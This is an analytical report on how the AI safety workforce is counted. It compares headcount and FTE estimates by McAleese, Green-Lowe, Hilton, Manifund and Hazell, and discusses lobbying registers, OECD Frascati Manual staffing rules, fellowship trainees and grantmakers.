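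He also asked why McAleese had included Google DeepMind but not other leading AI companies with safety or governance teams, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. He thought a case could be made for including all of them or none. The objection is partly wrong, because OpenAI is in both tables and Anthropic is in the technical one. But the printed count includes no governance staff at Anthropic or Meta, and xAI doesn't appear at all. McAleese promised to add more of the companies to the non-technical list. Adding ten governance FTEs for Anthropic, the same number McAleese gave OpenAI and DeepMind each, would raise the non-technical total by about 2%.

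Other readers were more worried about the technical figures for AI companies. McAleese listed 40 FTEs at Anthropic and 30 at Google DeepMind, numbers that a LessWrong commenter found surprisingly small. McAleese replied that he had worked from the companies' published research agendas and output, and had counted teams working full-time on technical safety or on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. He conceded that both companies had been growing fast and that he might have underestimated them. Another reader thought DeepMind's safety team already had more than 40 people.

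McAleese's approach also leaves out engineers who work on safety only some of the time. He acknowledged that their combined hours at a large company could be substantial.

### People outside AI safety organisations

Ben objected mainly to what McAleese called the count. He thought the post gives "the number of people working at AI safety organizations", which is useful to know but much smaller than the number of people working on AI safety. Many of the missing people work in universities, Ben's own area. He granted that the method also overcounts, because not everyone at an AI safety organisation works on AI safety, but he expected the undercount to be larger.

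McAleese agreed that he was using the staff of AI safety organisations as a proxy for the field. As an example of someone his count would miss, he described an academic who considers herself a language model researcher and divides her time between new alignment methods and ordinary benchmarking. Ben replied that the count also misses some researchers who spend nearly all their time on safety but neither describe their work that way nor belong to a safety organisation.

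The technical table includes academics, but mostly from university groups with a reputation in AI safety. University groups account for roughly 130 of its 604 active FTEs. Even for these groups, the numbers can be far off. The table gives 10 FTEs to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, where Ben works, but he put the true number of technical FTEs at about 18. McAleese estimated 25 for the same centre in 2022.

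People who don't belong to an organisation have also largely dropped out of the count. The 2022 tables had "Other" rows with 80 technical and 10 non-technical researchers. The 2025 tables have no "Other" rows, although Stephen Byrnes, an independent researcher, and Roman Yampolskiy, a professor, each have their own row. McAleese cites the more than 300 researchers who now have the tag "AI governance" on Google Scholar as evidence that the field has grown, but he doesn't add any of them to the total. In his reply to Ben, he said he might bring back an "other" category.

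The count also omits whole organisations. Ben said that many Chinese research groups were missing, including some that openly describe their work as AI safety, and suggested that certain American "responsible AI" initiatives might qualify, depending on the definition. Another reader knew of dozens of unlisted organisations that did at least some safety work. McAleese said he hadn't found them in his search and would start adding them.

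Kidd's essay gives a rough check on this. In a reply to a critic, he mentions about 150 organisations that promote AI safety. McAleese's printed tables contain 106 active organisations, counting those that appear in both tables only once. The gap of about 44 suggests that the tables are incomplete but doesn't prove it, because Kidd didn't publish a list with his figure and may have used a looser definition. Any missing organisations are probably smaller than average, since large ones are easier to find.

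One LessWrong commenter estimated the undercount by comparing McAleese's 2022 and 2025 figures for the same past years. The 2025 figures were much higher, as if each new search found people who had already been in the field. If the same thing happened again, the present technical count would be too low by 50–100%, and the true number would be between 900 and 1,200. McAleese replied that part of the revision came from a longer list of organisations, and the rest from a new assumption that each organisation had always been as large as it is now. Because that assumption raised the past figures without finding anyone who had been missed, the commenter's range is probably too high.

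The count omits academics and company researchers, most of whom would be on the technical side, and the broad institutes inflate the non-technical side. Correcting both errors would raise the technical share above 55%, while moving the field-builders to the non-technical side would lower it. The total of 1,100 is more likely too low than too high, but the six-to-five ratio of technical to non-technical staff could be wrong in either direction.

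### Counts since 2025

One reader asked McAleese for a follow-up in 2026, but he doesn't appear to have published one. Writers on LessWrong were still linking to the 2025 analysis in July 2026. The nearest thing to a newer count covers only AI companies. In a Bloomberg opinion column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) used a rough estimate of the companies' staffing to suggest that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight.

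McAleese's figures are compatible with that. His tables have 90 technical FTEs at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta, plus 20 in governance at DeepMind and OpenAI, and a large airliner can seat two or three times that total. But the agreement is weak evidence for either estimate, because Olson was also concerned with harms such as the effects of chatbots on mental health, and McAleese may not have been looking for staff who deal with those.

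## Counting policy researchers, lobbyists and communicators separately

McAleese's 2025 tables list 223 FTEs at governance organisations, but they don't show how many of these people study policy and how many try to get it adopted. Jason Green-Lowe tried to separate the two groups for the United States in *We're Not Advertising Enough* (2025), which he published under the name Mass Driver. He ran the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a small organisation that lobbied Congress for AI safety laws. He counted 202.5 FTE governance researchers and 55.75 FTE advocates, or about 3.6 researchers for every advocate.

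The post appeared on LessWrong on 22 May 2025, which is consistent with its contents, as the latest meeting Green-Lowe describes was in April 2025. His figures are therefore about four months older than McAleese's.

### Sorting by job title

Green-Lowe spent only a few hours looking up staff, mostly on the websites of relevant organisations and occasionally on LinkedIn. He counted people whose own biographies said they worked on AI governance, and he describes each decision as a snap judgment. He counted anyone who seemed to divide their time between AI and other subjects as half.

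Green-Lowe used job titles to sort people into researchers and advocates. Researchers, fellows and policy analysts counted as researchers, while government relations associates, communications directors and engagement specialists counted as advocates. For managers, Green-Lowe estimated how many of their staff did each kind of work and, where necessary, counted the manager as half a researcher and half an advocate.

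He also divided support, operations and fundraising staff according to how much research and advocacy their employer did. Suppose an institute has six researchers, two advocates and four operations staff. Three of the operations staff would count as researchers and one as an advocate, so the institute would add nine to the research total and three to the advocacy total. Its ratio would still be 3 to 1, but both figures would be 50% higher than the number of people doing the work. The true numbers of researchers and advocates are therefore lower than 202.5 and 55.75. Adding a separate estimate of operations staff to these figures will count some people twice.

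A job title may also not show what the job is for. *Introducing the Center for AI Policy*, CAIP's launch announcement, advertised for a policy analyst and a communications director. Green-Lowe's rule would count the analyst as a researcher and the director as an advocate, although CAIP wanted both to help get laws passed. *And the need for more AIS advocacy work*, by one of his former colleagues, defines advocacy as arguing for a policy and trying to influence decision-makers towards it. Research can qualify if the organisation makes sure it reaches policymakers. The colleague wrote reports that CAIP gave to congressional staff at briefings, but met few of them in person. That job counts as advocacy under the colleague's definition and probably as research under Green-Lowe's.

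A few wrong snap judgments in such cases are enough to change the result. Green-Lowe was confident that the true ratio, by his method, was between 3 and 4. Of the 258 FTEs in the count, moving nine from research to advocacy would take the ratio below 3, and moving five in the other direction would take it above 4.

### Who is missing

Most of Green-Lowe's exclusions removed people who would otherwise have counted as researchers, which lowered the ratio. He left out professors unless they had an explicit link to a research institute, policy institute or advocacy group. He also left out full-time students, except doctoral students who described themselves as employed full time in a research job. To keep his estimate conservative, he omitted all 22 staff of Epoch AI because they mostly predict trends in AI capabilities and work less on how to govern AI.

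The restriction to the United States also lowered the ratio. Green-Lowe generally counted people by where their organisation was based, but made exceptions for people whose titles indicated a different region. For example, he excluded "EU Fellows" at the American Future of Life Institute and included the director of US AI governance at the Future Society, which he thought could be considered European. He noted that three British groups employed 64 researchers: 32 at the Centre for the Governance of AI, 20 at Apollo Research and 12 at the Center on Long-Term Risk. He knew of no British group of similar size that lobbied the US government.

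Leaving out his ten colleagues at the Center for AI Policy (CAIP) raised the ratio. He excluded them because most of the field's institutional donors had refused to fund CAIP and he expected its staff to need jobs in other fields soon. A headcount would normally include people who still have their jobs. Soon after his forecast, though, in June 2025, CAIP stopped most of its active operations and laid off most of its staff, according to its website.

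The table shows how adding some of these people back changes the ratio. It counts everyone at CAIP as an advocate and everyone at Epoch as a researcher, which exaggerates both effects.

| Change to the count | Researchers | Advocates | Researchers per advocate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 202.5 | 55.75 | 3.6 |
| Add CAIP's 10 staff | 202.5 | 65.75 | 3.1 |
| Add Epoch AI's 22 staff | 224.5 | 55.75 | 4.0 |
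| Add both | 224.5 | 65.75 | 3.4 |
| Add the Centre for the Governance of AI | 234.5 | 55.75 | 4.2 |
| Add all three British groups | 266.5 | 55.75 | 4.8 |

The effects of excluding Epoch and CAIP nearly cancel out. Adding the 64 British researchers would make a larger difference, but including all of them is hard to justify because Apollo is better known for technical tests of AI models than for policy work.

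Green-Lowe's other exclusions affect the ratio less or not at all. Field-builders and government employees fit neither group, so leaving them out doesn't change the ratio. Leaving out most technical researchers doesn't change it either, although a few do technical work for policy purposes and might have added to the research side.

Green-Lowe's count is broader in one respect than a count of AI safety workers. He included anyone who seemed to support some active form of AI governance, and he says not everyone on his list would describe their work as AI safety. Hilton's rule, which covers only work aimed at existential risk, would exclude some of them.

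*And the need for more AIS advocacy work* applies Green-Lowe's researcher-to-advocate ratio to the governance side of the AI safety movement in general, without mentioning that the count covered only people working on US policy. The essay calls 3 to 1 conservative and 5 to 1 more realistic, but gives no calculation. With 202.5 researchers, a ratio of 5 to 1 would mean only about 40 advocates.

McAleese's worldwide tables give a similar ratio. Excluding government bodies, he counts about 300 FTEs under governance and research and 79 under advocacy, or 3.8 to 1. This only weakly supports Green-Lowe's figure because McAleese's governance label probably covers some lobbyists.

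### Researchers who also lobby

Some researchers present their findings to officials, and a count based on job titles gives them no credit for that. Green-Lowe tested how much this could matter by assuming that all 200 or so researchers spend 10% of their time on advocacy and are half as effective per hour as full-time advocates:

- Research time lost: 200 × 10% = 20 FTE
- Advocacy gained: 20 × ½ = 10 full-time advocates' worth of work
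- Result: roughly 180 researchers to 65 advocates, or about 2.8 to 1

He gives several reasons for the discount. Full-time advocates can practise their pitch and learn from the reactions they get. Their employers can afford an office near Capitol Hill and expensive subscriptions for following Congress. He also thinks people who like quiet research tend to be less suited to advocacy. These reasons are plausible, but he didn't take the 10% or the one half from data, and he calls the assumptions "somewhat generous".

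With the discount, 20 FTEs are subtracted from research but only 10 are added to advocacy, so the 65 measures effective advocacy rather than working time. If we count only time, all 20 FTEs move to advocacy and the ratio falls to 2.4. Advocates also do some research. CAIP, for example, published original reports on whistleblowers and on competition with China. If advocates spend 10% of their time on research, the ratio rises again to about 2.7.

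Researchers would have to spend about 36% of their time on advocacy for the two groups to be equal in hours, or 48% with Green-Lowe's discount. That seems a lot for people whose main job is research. Whether they spend that much also depends on what counts as an hour of advocacy. Green-Lowe doubts that posting a paper with recommendations on an organisation's website reaches many policymakers, and he gives only slightly more credit for answering a federal agency's request for comments. A researcher who counts both as advocacy could sincerely report a much larger share than he would accept.

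### A private list and an interested author

Green-Lowe did not publish his list of people and organisations. He said some AI policy groups prefer to look like mainstream think tanks or want to avoid attacks from politicians such as Senator Ted Cruz. He thought this caution was misguided, since all his information was public, but he feared that a dispute about the list would distract readers from his argument. He offered to share it with people who had a specific concern and gave their real names, though anyone he didn't know would have to speak to him by video first.

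Readers therefore can't check his snap judgments, see which organisations he missed, or tell how he treated employers that are hard to classify. For example, his published rules don't mention policy staff at AI companies, who might be researchers, lobbyists or both. He pointed out that anyone could repeat the exercise in a few hours, but a second person would make different snap judgments, and without the original list nobody could tell which ones caused the difference between the two counts.

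The readers who replied to the post on the Effective Altruism Forum didn't question the figures either, or ask how particular organisations had been sorted. One praised the argument and complained that too many people want to work remotely behind a computer. Another agreed with much of the argument but thought research was still very important, because good enough answers about policy didn't yet exist.

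Green-Lowe also had a stake in the ratio being high. He had opened the same series of posts with an appeal for donations, warning that CAIP would have to close unless it found money within 30 days. His later summary of the series, *An Activist View of AI Governance*, uses the ratio to argue that funders should spend more on advocacy, which he believes should employ more people than research does.

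He doesn't seem to have chosen his rules to produce a high ratio, however. He left out Epoch, the British groups and most professors, though including them would have raised it, and he published the adjustment for researchers who lobby. Excluding his own colleagues helped his case, but including them would still leave about three researchers for every advocate. His stake in the result is more worrying for the many small decisions about titles and biographies, which readers can't see.

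### What a lobbying register records

A public register seems a more objective source, at least for lobbyists. Under the US Lobbying Disclosure Act, a person counts as a lobbyist for an employer or client if their paid work for it includes more than one lobbying contact with federal officials, and if lobbying takes up at least 20% of the time they work for it over three months. Preparation and background research for those contacts count towards the 20%.

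Registration also has a separate financial threshold. According to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Notices and Announcements*, since January 2025 an organisation with its own lobbyists has not had to register if it spends no more than $16,000 on lobbying in a quarter. For a lobbying firm, the limit is $3,500 in income from a client. Inside Political Law's *LDA's Registration Thresholds Increase for Lobbyist Employers and Lobbying Firms* (2025) explains that an employer of anyone who meets the fairly demanding tests for a lobbyist will almost always exceed these low limits, but that the limits can matter for smaller organisations and non-profits.

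Many AI safety groups are small enough for that exception. If a group's only lobbyist earns $100,000 a year and spends half her time lobbying, her pay for that work is $12,500 a quarter. Unless the group has at least another $3,500 in lobbying costs, it need not register, and half an FTE of lobbying does not appear in the record.

The number of registrations is also a poor guide to the number of lobbyists. The US Government Accountability Office explains in *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* that an organisation files one registration for each client its employees lobby for. A company with ten in-house lobbyists can therefore have a single registration, while one lobbyist at a firm with eight clients could appear in eight registrations.

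Counting distinct names avoids that problem but still doesn't measure FTEs. Someone who lobbies for a fifth of her time and someone who lobbies full-time each appear once, so ten names could represent anywhere from two to ten FTEs. Five researchers at an institute who each spend 15% of their time lobbying do 0.75 FTEs of lobbying in total, but none of them has to be listed.

The law also covers only federal lobbying. *And the need for more AIS advocacy work* lists seven organisations that were active in 2025, and the federal register would cover some of them much better than others. The AI Policy Network had lobbied Congress since early 2024, which the register is meant to capture. The Secure AI Project concentrated on state legislatures and helped with bills in California and New York, so most of its work would be missing. Encode AI worked at both levels. Americans for Responsible Innovation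 had the largest team, but that team included a policy research group as well as advocates, so even a complete list of its lobbyists would be much shorter than its staff page.

The EU Transparency Register records working time more directly. Organisations that try to influence EU policy report how many people do so and what share of their time it takes, from 10% to 100%, and the register converts the answers into FTEs. The figure covers meetings with officials, communication campaigns, and position papers or research intended to influence policy, so a policy researcher and a lobbyist can both contribute to it. FTEs are the right unit for a count like Green-Lowe's, but the register doesn't separate his two groups. The American register does identify lobbyists, though without recording their hours.

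### Lobbyists for AI companies

Green-Lowe left out people who think private companies alone should make decisions about AI. This excludes much of the opposition to AI safety laws, which has far more lobbyists. In the next post of his series, he counted 299 federal lobbyists in 2024 at four companies: 126 at Amazon, 90 at Alphabet, 65 at Meta and 18 at OpenAI. That is more than five times the 55.75 advocates he counted.

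The two figures measure different things, since the 299 are individual lobbyists and the 55.75 FTEs include communicators and a share of support staff. The companies also lobby on matters such as copyright, electricity and privacy, and Green-Lowe acknowledged that most of these lobbyists would have jobs even if nobody campaigned for AI safety. If they spent a fifth of their time on AI, they would amount to about 60 FTEs, close to his count of advocates. OpenAI's 18 lobbyists are a fairer comparison because AI is the company's whole business.

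A reader objected that the number of lobbyists is a poor measure of influence. Green-Lowe agreed, and said he had meant the 299 to show how many people might notice a bill. He thought a better measure would be total spending on lobbyists, advertising, public relations and campaign donations. He didn't have those figures for the companies, but was confident that the industry spent far more than AI safety groups.

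*And the need for more AIS advocacy work* roughly estimates that the safety side spends $20 million a year on direct advocacy, or 2.5% of an assumed $800 million spent on AI safety. CAIP said it would need $150,000 a month to resume work, which is $180,000 a year for each of ten staff. At that rate, $20 million would employ about 110 people, twice as many advocates as Green-Lowe found. But the essay's 90% range for advocacy's share of spending is 1% to 15%, or about 45 to 670 people. That range is consistent with Green-Lowe's count but too wide to confirm it.

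### Communicators and volunteers

Green-Lowe counts a communications director as an advocate. His former colleague's definition also requires the person to be trying to persuade decision-makers to support a policy. A writer who explains to the public how AI systems can deceive their users, but doesn't call for a particular law, is an advocate by title but not by that definition. A lobbying register is narrower still, since it leaves out people who only address the public.

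Coalition organisers are similar. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* quotes Alex McCoy, head of left coalition at Humans First, a political advocacy group. A staff-page count would presumably class him as an advocate, since his title resembles "engagement specialist". Whether he belonged in the federal register would depend on how often he contacted officials himself. The article argues that AI safety has traditionally excluded the public, with much of the discussion held privately among researchers, executives and policymakers. If more groups now turn to the public, they will probably hire people for jobs like his, and a count of registered lobbyists would miss much of the change.

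Volunteers are harder to count because they have no job title and may not appear on a staff page. CAIP launched with three staff and, according to its announcement, "many volunteers". PauseAI, which McAleese counts as 20 FTEs, depends on volunteers far more. *And the need for more AIS advocacy work* describes PauseAI US as a nationwide organization with more than 15 local groups, which hold public information sessions and workshops where people contact their elected representatives. PauseAI US also lobbies directly, and its efforts in Washington and local districts led to more than 100 meetings with federal and state policymakers.

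Suppose each of 15 local groups has ten volunteers who give two hours a week. They would add 150 people to a headcount but only 7.5 FTEs, assuming a 40-hour week. Adding those 7.5 FTEs to Green-Lowe's advocates would lower his ratio from 3.6 to 3.2. Adding all 150 people would lower it much further, because the volunteers would outnumber the paid advocates. The US lobbying register would include none of them, because they aren't paid.

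The FTE figure could still undervalue volunteers. Someone who persuades 20 neighbours to write to their senator may spend very little time on it, and politicians may take more notice of constituents than of a professional. But a count of working hours can't show how much influence volunteers have.

### Officials who carry out policy

Green-Lowe left out government employees because they aren't supposed to advocate for particular policies. Yet in the same post he ranks jobs by how directly they can change the incentives of AI companies, and puts legislators, regulators and prosecutors at the top because they act on companies directly. Advocates are one step away because they have to persuade officials, and people who draft bills for advocates are two steps away. His count therefore omits the people whose work he considers most direct. Leaving them out makes sense for comparing two groups that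 try to influence government from outside, but any total for direct work based on his count would be incomplete.

McAleese's governance figure includes officials, though they need their own category. If the count is limited to the United States, as Green-Lowe's is, McAleese's tables would add only the ten FTEs at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

Including congressional staff would add many people to a headcount but little working time. In Green-Lowe's illustration, a staffer works 3,000 hours a year, divided among about six policy areas with around 20 topics each, so AI, as one topic, gets about 25 hours. One such staffer for each of the 535 members of Congress would add 535 people to a headcount but fewer than five FTEs. Some offices have a specialist who spends far more time on AI, so the real FTE total is probably higher.

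Some people outside government also carry out policy without campaigning for it. Green-Lowe suggests that auditors, insurers and members of standards committees could belong with officials if AI companies had to satisfy them before releasing a model. Compliance staff at the companies are in a similar position. An employee who prepares a legally required safety report isn't studying the law or lobbying to change it, so a count with columns only for researchers and advocates has no category for her.

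## Counting operations staff, training-programme staff and grantmakers

Green-Lowe divided operations staff between his researchers and his advocates, and McAleese's 2025 tables have no label for them. Hilton estimated support staff separately, at around 800 people in complementary roles. They make up two thirds of his whole-workforce total of 1,200, so the reliability of the total depends on the method he used to estimate the 800.

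### How Hilton reached 800

Hilton estimated the number of support staff from staffing ratios rather than counting them directly. He took the relevant organisations for which the AI Watch database recorded enough researchers, calculated the ratio of researchers to total staff at each one in 2022, and used the mean ratio to scale up to the whole field. This gave a mean of 770 FTE support staff, which he rounded to 800, with a 90% interval from 2 to 2,357.

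Combining his three sources for direct work gives about 419 FTEs before rounding, so 770 supporting staff would be about 1.8 for every direct worker. At that rate, an institute with ten researchers would employ another 18 people to handle its finances, hiring, events and so on.

The lower end of the interval can't be right. AI Impacts alone, the small research group whose website McAleese checked in 2022, had two support staff. The figure is so low because of how Hilton modelled the ratio. He assumed a normal distribution, the symmetrical bell curve, and set its width from the standard deviation of the ratios, which measures how far organisations typically lie from the average. If the interval leaves out 5% at each end, a lower bound of almost zero means that:

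average ratio − 1.645 × standard deviation ≈ 0

With an average of 1.8 support staff per direct worker, the standard deviation must have been about 1.1. The same distance above the average gives a ratio of about 3.7, or roughly 1,540 support staff for 419 direct workers. The remaining difference between 1,540 and 2,357 presumably comes from Hilton's uncertainty about the number of direct workers.

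Hilton's interval is probably wider than it needed to be, because he used the standard deviation, which measures how much organisations differ from one another. He needed the uncertainty in the average, which shrinks as the sample grows. He doesn't give the number of organisations in his sample. If there were 16, the uncertainty in the average would be a quarter of the standard deviation, and the estimate for 419 direct workers would be about 580 to 960 support staff. That range could still be wrong, because organisations with good data in AI Watch may not resemble the rest.

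Taking the mean of the ratios also gives a tiny group as much weight as a large institute. Suppose one organisation has two researchers and eight support staff, and another has 20 researchers and ten support staff. Their ratios of support staff to researchers are 4 and 0.5, with a mean of 2.25. But together they have 18 support staff for 22 researchers, a ratio of about 0.8. For 419 direct workers, the mean ratio gives about 940 support staff, while the combined ratio gives about 340.

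Hilton's method also counts everyone who isn't a researcher as support staff. The 770 may therefore include lobbyists at governance organisations, although Hilton defined advocacy as direct work. It may also include some engineers at AI companies, because Rice listed whole staffs where he couldn't tell who worked on safety. But the sample could not have included a career-advice service, because an organisation without researchers has no usable ratio, and AI Watch leaves out funders. The 770 is best understood as a rough guess at the number of support staff inside research organisations, which would leave out most grantmakers and many field-builders.

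### Direct and indirect support in the Frascati Manual

Statistical offices face the same problem when they count laboratory staff. In the *Frascati Manual*, the OECD defines researchers as professionals who create new knowledge. Technicians carry out scientific and technical tasks, normally under a researcher's supervision. Other supporting staff are craftsmen and administrative, secretarial and clerical workers "participating in R&D projects or directly associated with such projects".

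The word "directly" excludes a lot of people. In the OECD's example, an accountant who manages the budget of one large project and works only for that research team counts as other supporting staff. But if she belongs to a general accounting branch that handles several teams' budgets, she provides an indirect service and doesn't count as research personnel. The OECD also treats central personnel departments, central libraries, security, cleaning and canteens as indirect support.

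Statistical offices still include these workers' pay in research spending, under "other current costs", along with overheads such as office expenses and insurance. If only part of an organisation's work is research, they include only the research share of these costs. The spending figures can therefore include the salaries of people who are missing from the staff figures, so dividing spending by the number of staff would overstate the cost of each worker.

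The table applies these rules to three jobs common in AI safety. The OECD discusses only the accountant by name, so the other rows are interpretations.

| Worker | Treatment under the *Frascati Manual* | Whole-workforce count |
|---|---|---:|
| Head of operations who serves a small institute's only research team | Other supporting staff | 1 |
| Head of operations who runs central departments for many teams | Overhead | 1 |
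| Events manager who runs workshops for a research project | Other supporting staff | 1 |
| Events manager who runs careers conferences | Outside research and development | 1 |
| Accountant at an outside firm | Bought-in service, part of overhead | 0 |

The head of operations is the hardest role to classify. Managers who deal mainly with finance, personnel and general administration count as other supporting staff only to the extent that they serve research directly. In an institute with ten employees and one research programme, almost everything the head of operations does helps the same few researchers. If the organisation also lobbies and trains people, much of the job has nothing to do with research, and the role looks more like that of the accountant in the general branch.

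An events manager's classification depends on the event. If a research team needs a workshop to plan its experiments or collect expert judgments, organising it is part of the research. A careers conference isn't research, though it may bring more people into the field.

The outside accountant is the easiest case, because the OECD specifically excludes accounting services that an organisation buys from another firm. A whole-workforce count based on staff pages would leave her out too. If the institute hired her instead, that count would include her, even though her work had not changed.

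Green-Lowe sorted people by job title, which these rules also advise against. The OECD warns statistical offices not to classify people by job title, qualifications or seniority alone, because the classification depends on the task. Someone employed as a researcher who spends a project running other people's tests counts as a technician on that project. Counts of the AI safety workforce have no technician category, and Hilton grouped researchers and engineers together. The technical total therefore doesn't show how many people choose the research questions and how many carry out the experiments.

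Under the rules, managers who plan the scientific and technical side of a researcher's work count as researchers, whether or not they run experiments themselves. Some research managers at MATS might qualify, though one who mainly coaches participants and keeps them on schedule probably wouldn't.

The Frascati Manual covers only research and development, so it can't supply a boundary for the whole field. It leaves out lobbyists, and also foundations' grantmakers, because the OECD excludes raising, managing and distributing money for research grants. A policy researcher could count, as could an assistant who works only on her project. A strict Frascati count would therefore differ from all three boundaries used for AI safety. Compared with a direct-work count, it would add some support staff and leave out advocates.

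### Finance officers and programme managers

The Frascati test depends on whose work a support worker helps with. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* divides operations into "hard" operations, such as finance, and "soft" operations, such as programme management. This split suggests another possible test based on whether the job requires knowledge of the field.

The two tests can give opposite answers. A finance officer who works for a single research team counts under the Frascati rules, but could do the job without knowing anything about AI risk. A manager who selects people for a governance fellowship needs to know the field well, but might not support any particular research project.

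Whether an operations job requires familiarity with AI safety also depends on the size of the employer. In a small organisation, one generalist may manage contracts, answer the shared mailbox, coordinate recruitment and handle payroll. As a rule of thumb, according to the review, almost all operations jobs in such organisations require some familiarity with AI safety. Larger organisations can hire finance specialists who don't need it. When an institute grows from five people to 50, its operations team can therefore grow much faster than the number of operations staff who understand the field.

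Take the hypothetical ten-person institute from the start of the report, and suppose its four operations staff are a head of operations, a programme manager, a finance officer and a lawyer:

- All employees: 10
- Without the finance officer and the lawyer: 8
- All employees, if the institute buys its finance and legal work from outside firms: 8

One advantage of leaving out finance and legal staff is that the count stays at eight whether the institute employs these two people or buys the same services. But that count understates how much labour the institute needs, so someone planning a budget or an office would want to count all ten.

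Field-building is closer to programme management than to finance. The review describes field-building jobs as often requiring more strategic judgement than other operations work. Someone who designs a fellowship has to guess what kinds of workers the field will need by the time the fellows finish. An adviser to donors has to know which organisations do good work. If a count leaves out accountants because their skills aren't specific to AI safety, that reason doesn't apply to these people.

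### Staff and trainees

A training programme employs a few people and trains many more. McAleese listed 20 FTEs at MATS in 2025. Alexander Berger, chief executive of Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, says MATS now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 fellows each (quoted in Hazell 2026, *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*). That is about five fellows per staff member while a cohort is in session. The first cohort had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff, so a count of full-time employees would have missed the programme.

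*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* projects that 2,000 to 2,500 people across the field will graduate from research fellowships in 2026. The review also identifies 15 to 20 governance and policy fellowships, and its best guess for the number of people who finish them each year is in the mid-hundreds. The larger figure comes from a discussion of technical jobs, so it probably excludes the governance fellows, though this isn't explicit in the review.

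Adding 2,000 to 2,500 fellows to McAleese's 1,100 would give a total of 3,100 to 3,600, about two thirds of them trainees. But this mixes two units. The 1,100 are FTEs, while the fellows are individuals who may each spend only a few months in a programme. The OECD's rule for part-year work is simple: someone who does research full time for six months of the year is 0.5 FTE. The review gives no average length for the fellowships, so the table tries three:

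| Length of fellowship | FTE per fellow | FTEs from 2,000–2,500 fellows | Total with McAleese's 1,100 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Six months, full time | 0.5 | 1,000–1,250 | 2,100–2,350 |
| Three months, full time | 0.25 | 500–625 | 1,600–1,725 |
| Three months, half time | 0.125 | 250–310 | 1,350–1,410 |

Even the shortest fellowships would raise the total by almost a quarter. If 500 people finish governance fellowships in a year, counting each as one person would double McAleese's non-technical group. Counting each as three months of full-time work would add 125 FTEs, increasing the group by about a quarter.

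A headcount also depends on whether it covers a single date or a whole year. The OECD prefers to count the people present on a given date, because adding up everyone who took part during a year tends to count some of them twice. In a yearly total, a fellow who graduates in May and joins a research institute in June would count as both a trainee and an employee, and someone who completes two fellowships would count as two trainees. If the 2,000 to 2,500 fellows each stayed for three months and the programmes ran evenly through the year, only 500 to 625 would be in training on any one day.

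Whether training-programme participants belong in the count depends on what they do. Hilton left out people who were still building up their skills. But the OECD includes doctoral students who do research for the organisation that hosts them, and some master's students, though not students who do only independent research. It recommends counting students separately as far as possible. A MATS fellow who runs experiments with a mentor resembles the doctoral students the OECD includes, but someone taking an introductory course doesn't. A separate line for research fellows would let readers include or ignore them, which no published count currently allows.

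Graduates shouldn't automatically be added to the workforce total when they finish, either. MATS reports that 80% of its alumni from before 2025 went on to work on AI safety. If the same were true of all 2026 graduates, between 1,600 and 2,000 people would enter the field in one year, more than McAleese's total for 2025. According to the review, fellowships in general are quite unlikely to do much better than 80% and might do worse, especially short and remote ones. Some graduates may also have worked in the field already.

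Depending on the source, a single training organisation, BlueDot Impact, could add anywhere from zero to 20 people to a count of the field. BlueDot trains people for work on AI safety and also makes grants, so it appears in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest of the field's funders from Manifund, a platform for funding projects in public. When Manifund last updated the digest, on 1 November 2026, BlueDot's website listed 18 people but described a team of 20. Its chief executive had said 15 in September. The team had grown from six to 20 in six months, so the lower figures may have been out of date. Manifund's table gives BlueDot only one FTE because the table covers grantmaking, and McAleese's printed tables don't include BlueDot.

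Staff figures are even less informative about programmes that rely on local organisers. According to the review, Kairos, which supports AI safety groups at universities, had only three employees until the spring of 2026, a count that leaves out the students who run the groups.

### Estimates of the number of grantmakers

Hazell estimates that 30 to 60 FTEs worldwide investigate AI safety grants and recommend which ones to make. He had just spent two and a half years as a grantmaker on Coefficient Giving's AI governance and policy team, so he knew many of the people involved. But he made the estimate in 20 minutes, in March 2026, and had low confidence in it. Including the leaders of grant programmes, advisers and people in similar roles would raise the estimate to perhaps 70 to 90.

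Hazell's description of the job suggests that a full-time grantmaker does less than one FTE of grantmaking. He guesses that he spent a third of his time on other things, such as advising grantees on strategy, suggesting candidates for their vacancies and introducing people who might work together. He warns that other grantmakers might have very different experiences, but if his were typical, 30 to 60 grantmakers would do 20 to 40 FTEs of grantmaking. A count based on tasks would classify much of the rest as field-building.

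Manifund used a wider definition. Its table covers 13 funders and gives an FTE figure for each, often a best guess from public information:

| Funder | FTEs for AI safety |
|---|---:|
| Coefficient Giving | 75 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 18 |
| Astralis Foundation | 12 |
| Macroscopic | 11 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 10 |
| Eight others | 14 |
| Total | 140 |

The total is more than twice the upper end of Hazell's narrower range. Most of the difference comes from support staff, as the figure for Coefficient Giving shows. The foundation has 217 employees, of whom 119 work on grants, 43 of them on teams that focus on AI. The other 98 work on operations, communications, partnerships and the like for all of its causes. Manifund assigned some of them to AI safety. A strict division in proportion to grant staff would look like this:

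- AI share of grant staff: 43 ÷ 119 ≈ 36%
- AI share of the other staff: 98 × 36% ≈ 35
- Total for AI safety: 43 + 35 = 78

Manifund's estimate is 75, so it must have assigned about 32 of the other staff to AI safety. The small difference could be due to rounding or a decision to leave a few people out. Coefficient Giving's public records show $409 million in AI safety grants in 2025, about 40% of the little over $1 billion granted for all causes. Assigning the same share of the other staff to AI safety would raise the total only slightly, to about 82.

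Both methods assume that every cause needs support in proportion to its size. A lawyer might spend far more time on a complicated AI grant than on a routine grant to a charity that the foundation has supported for years. Without time records, nobody outside the foundation can correct for this.

The same figures provide a rough check on Hilton's ratio. Coefficient Giving has 119 people who work on grants and 98 other employees, or about 0.8 other employees per grant worker, less than half of Hilton's 1.8. This is only one employer, and it is a foundation rather than a research institute, but it is large and has communications and partnerships staff. The average research group seems unlikely to need more than twice as much support per person.

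Taking out the 32 support staff at Coefficient Giving reduces Manifund's total from 140 to 108. Manifund assigned about half of Longview's 37 employees, or 18, to AI safety, but only ten belong to Longview's AI programme. Using ten instead of 18 brings the total to 100. That is close to Hazell's wider range of 70 to 90, especially since Manifund's figures are seven months newer and still include operations staff at some of the other funders.

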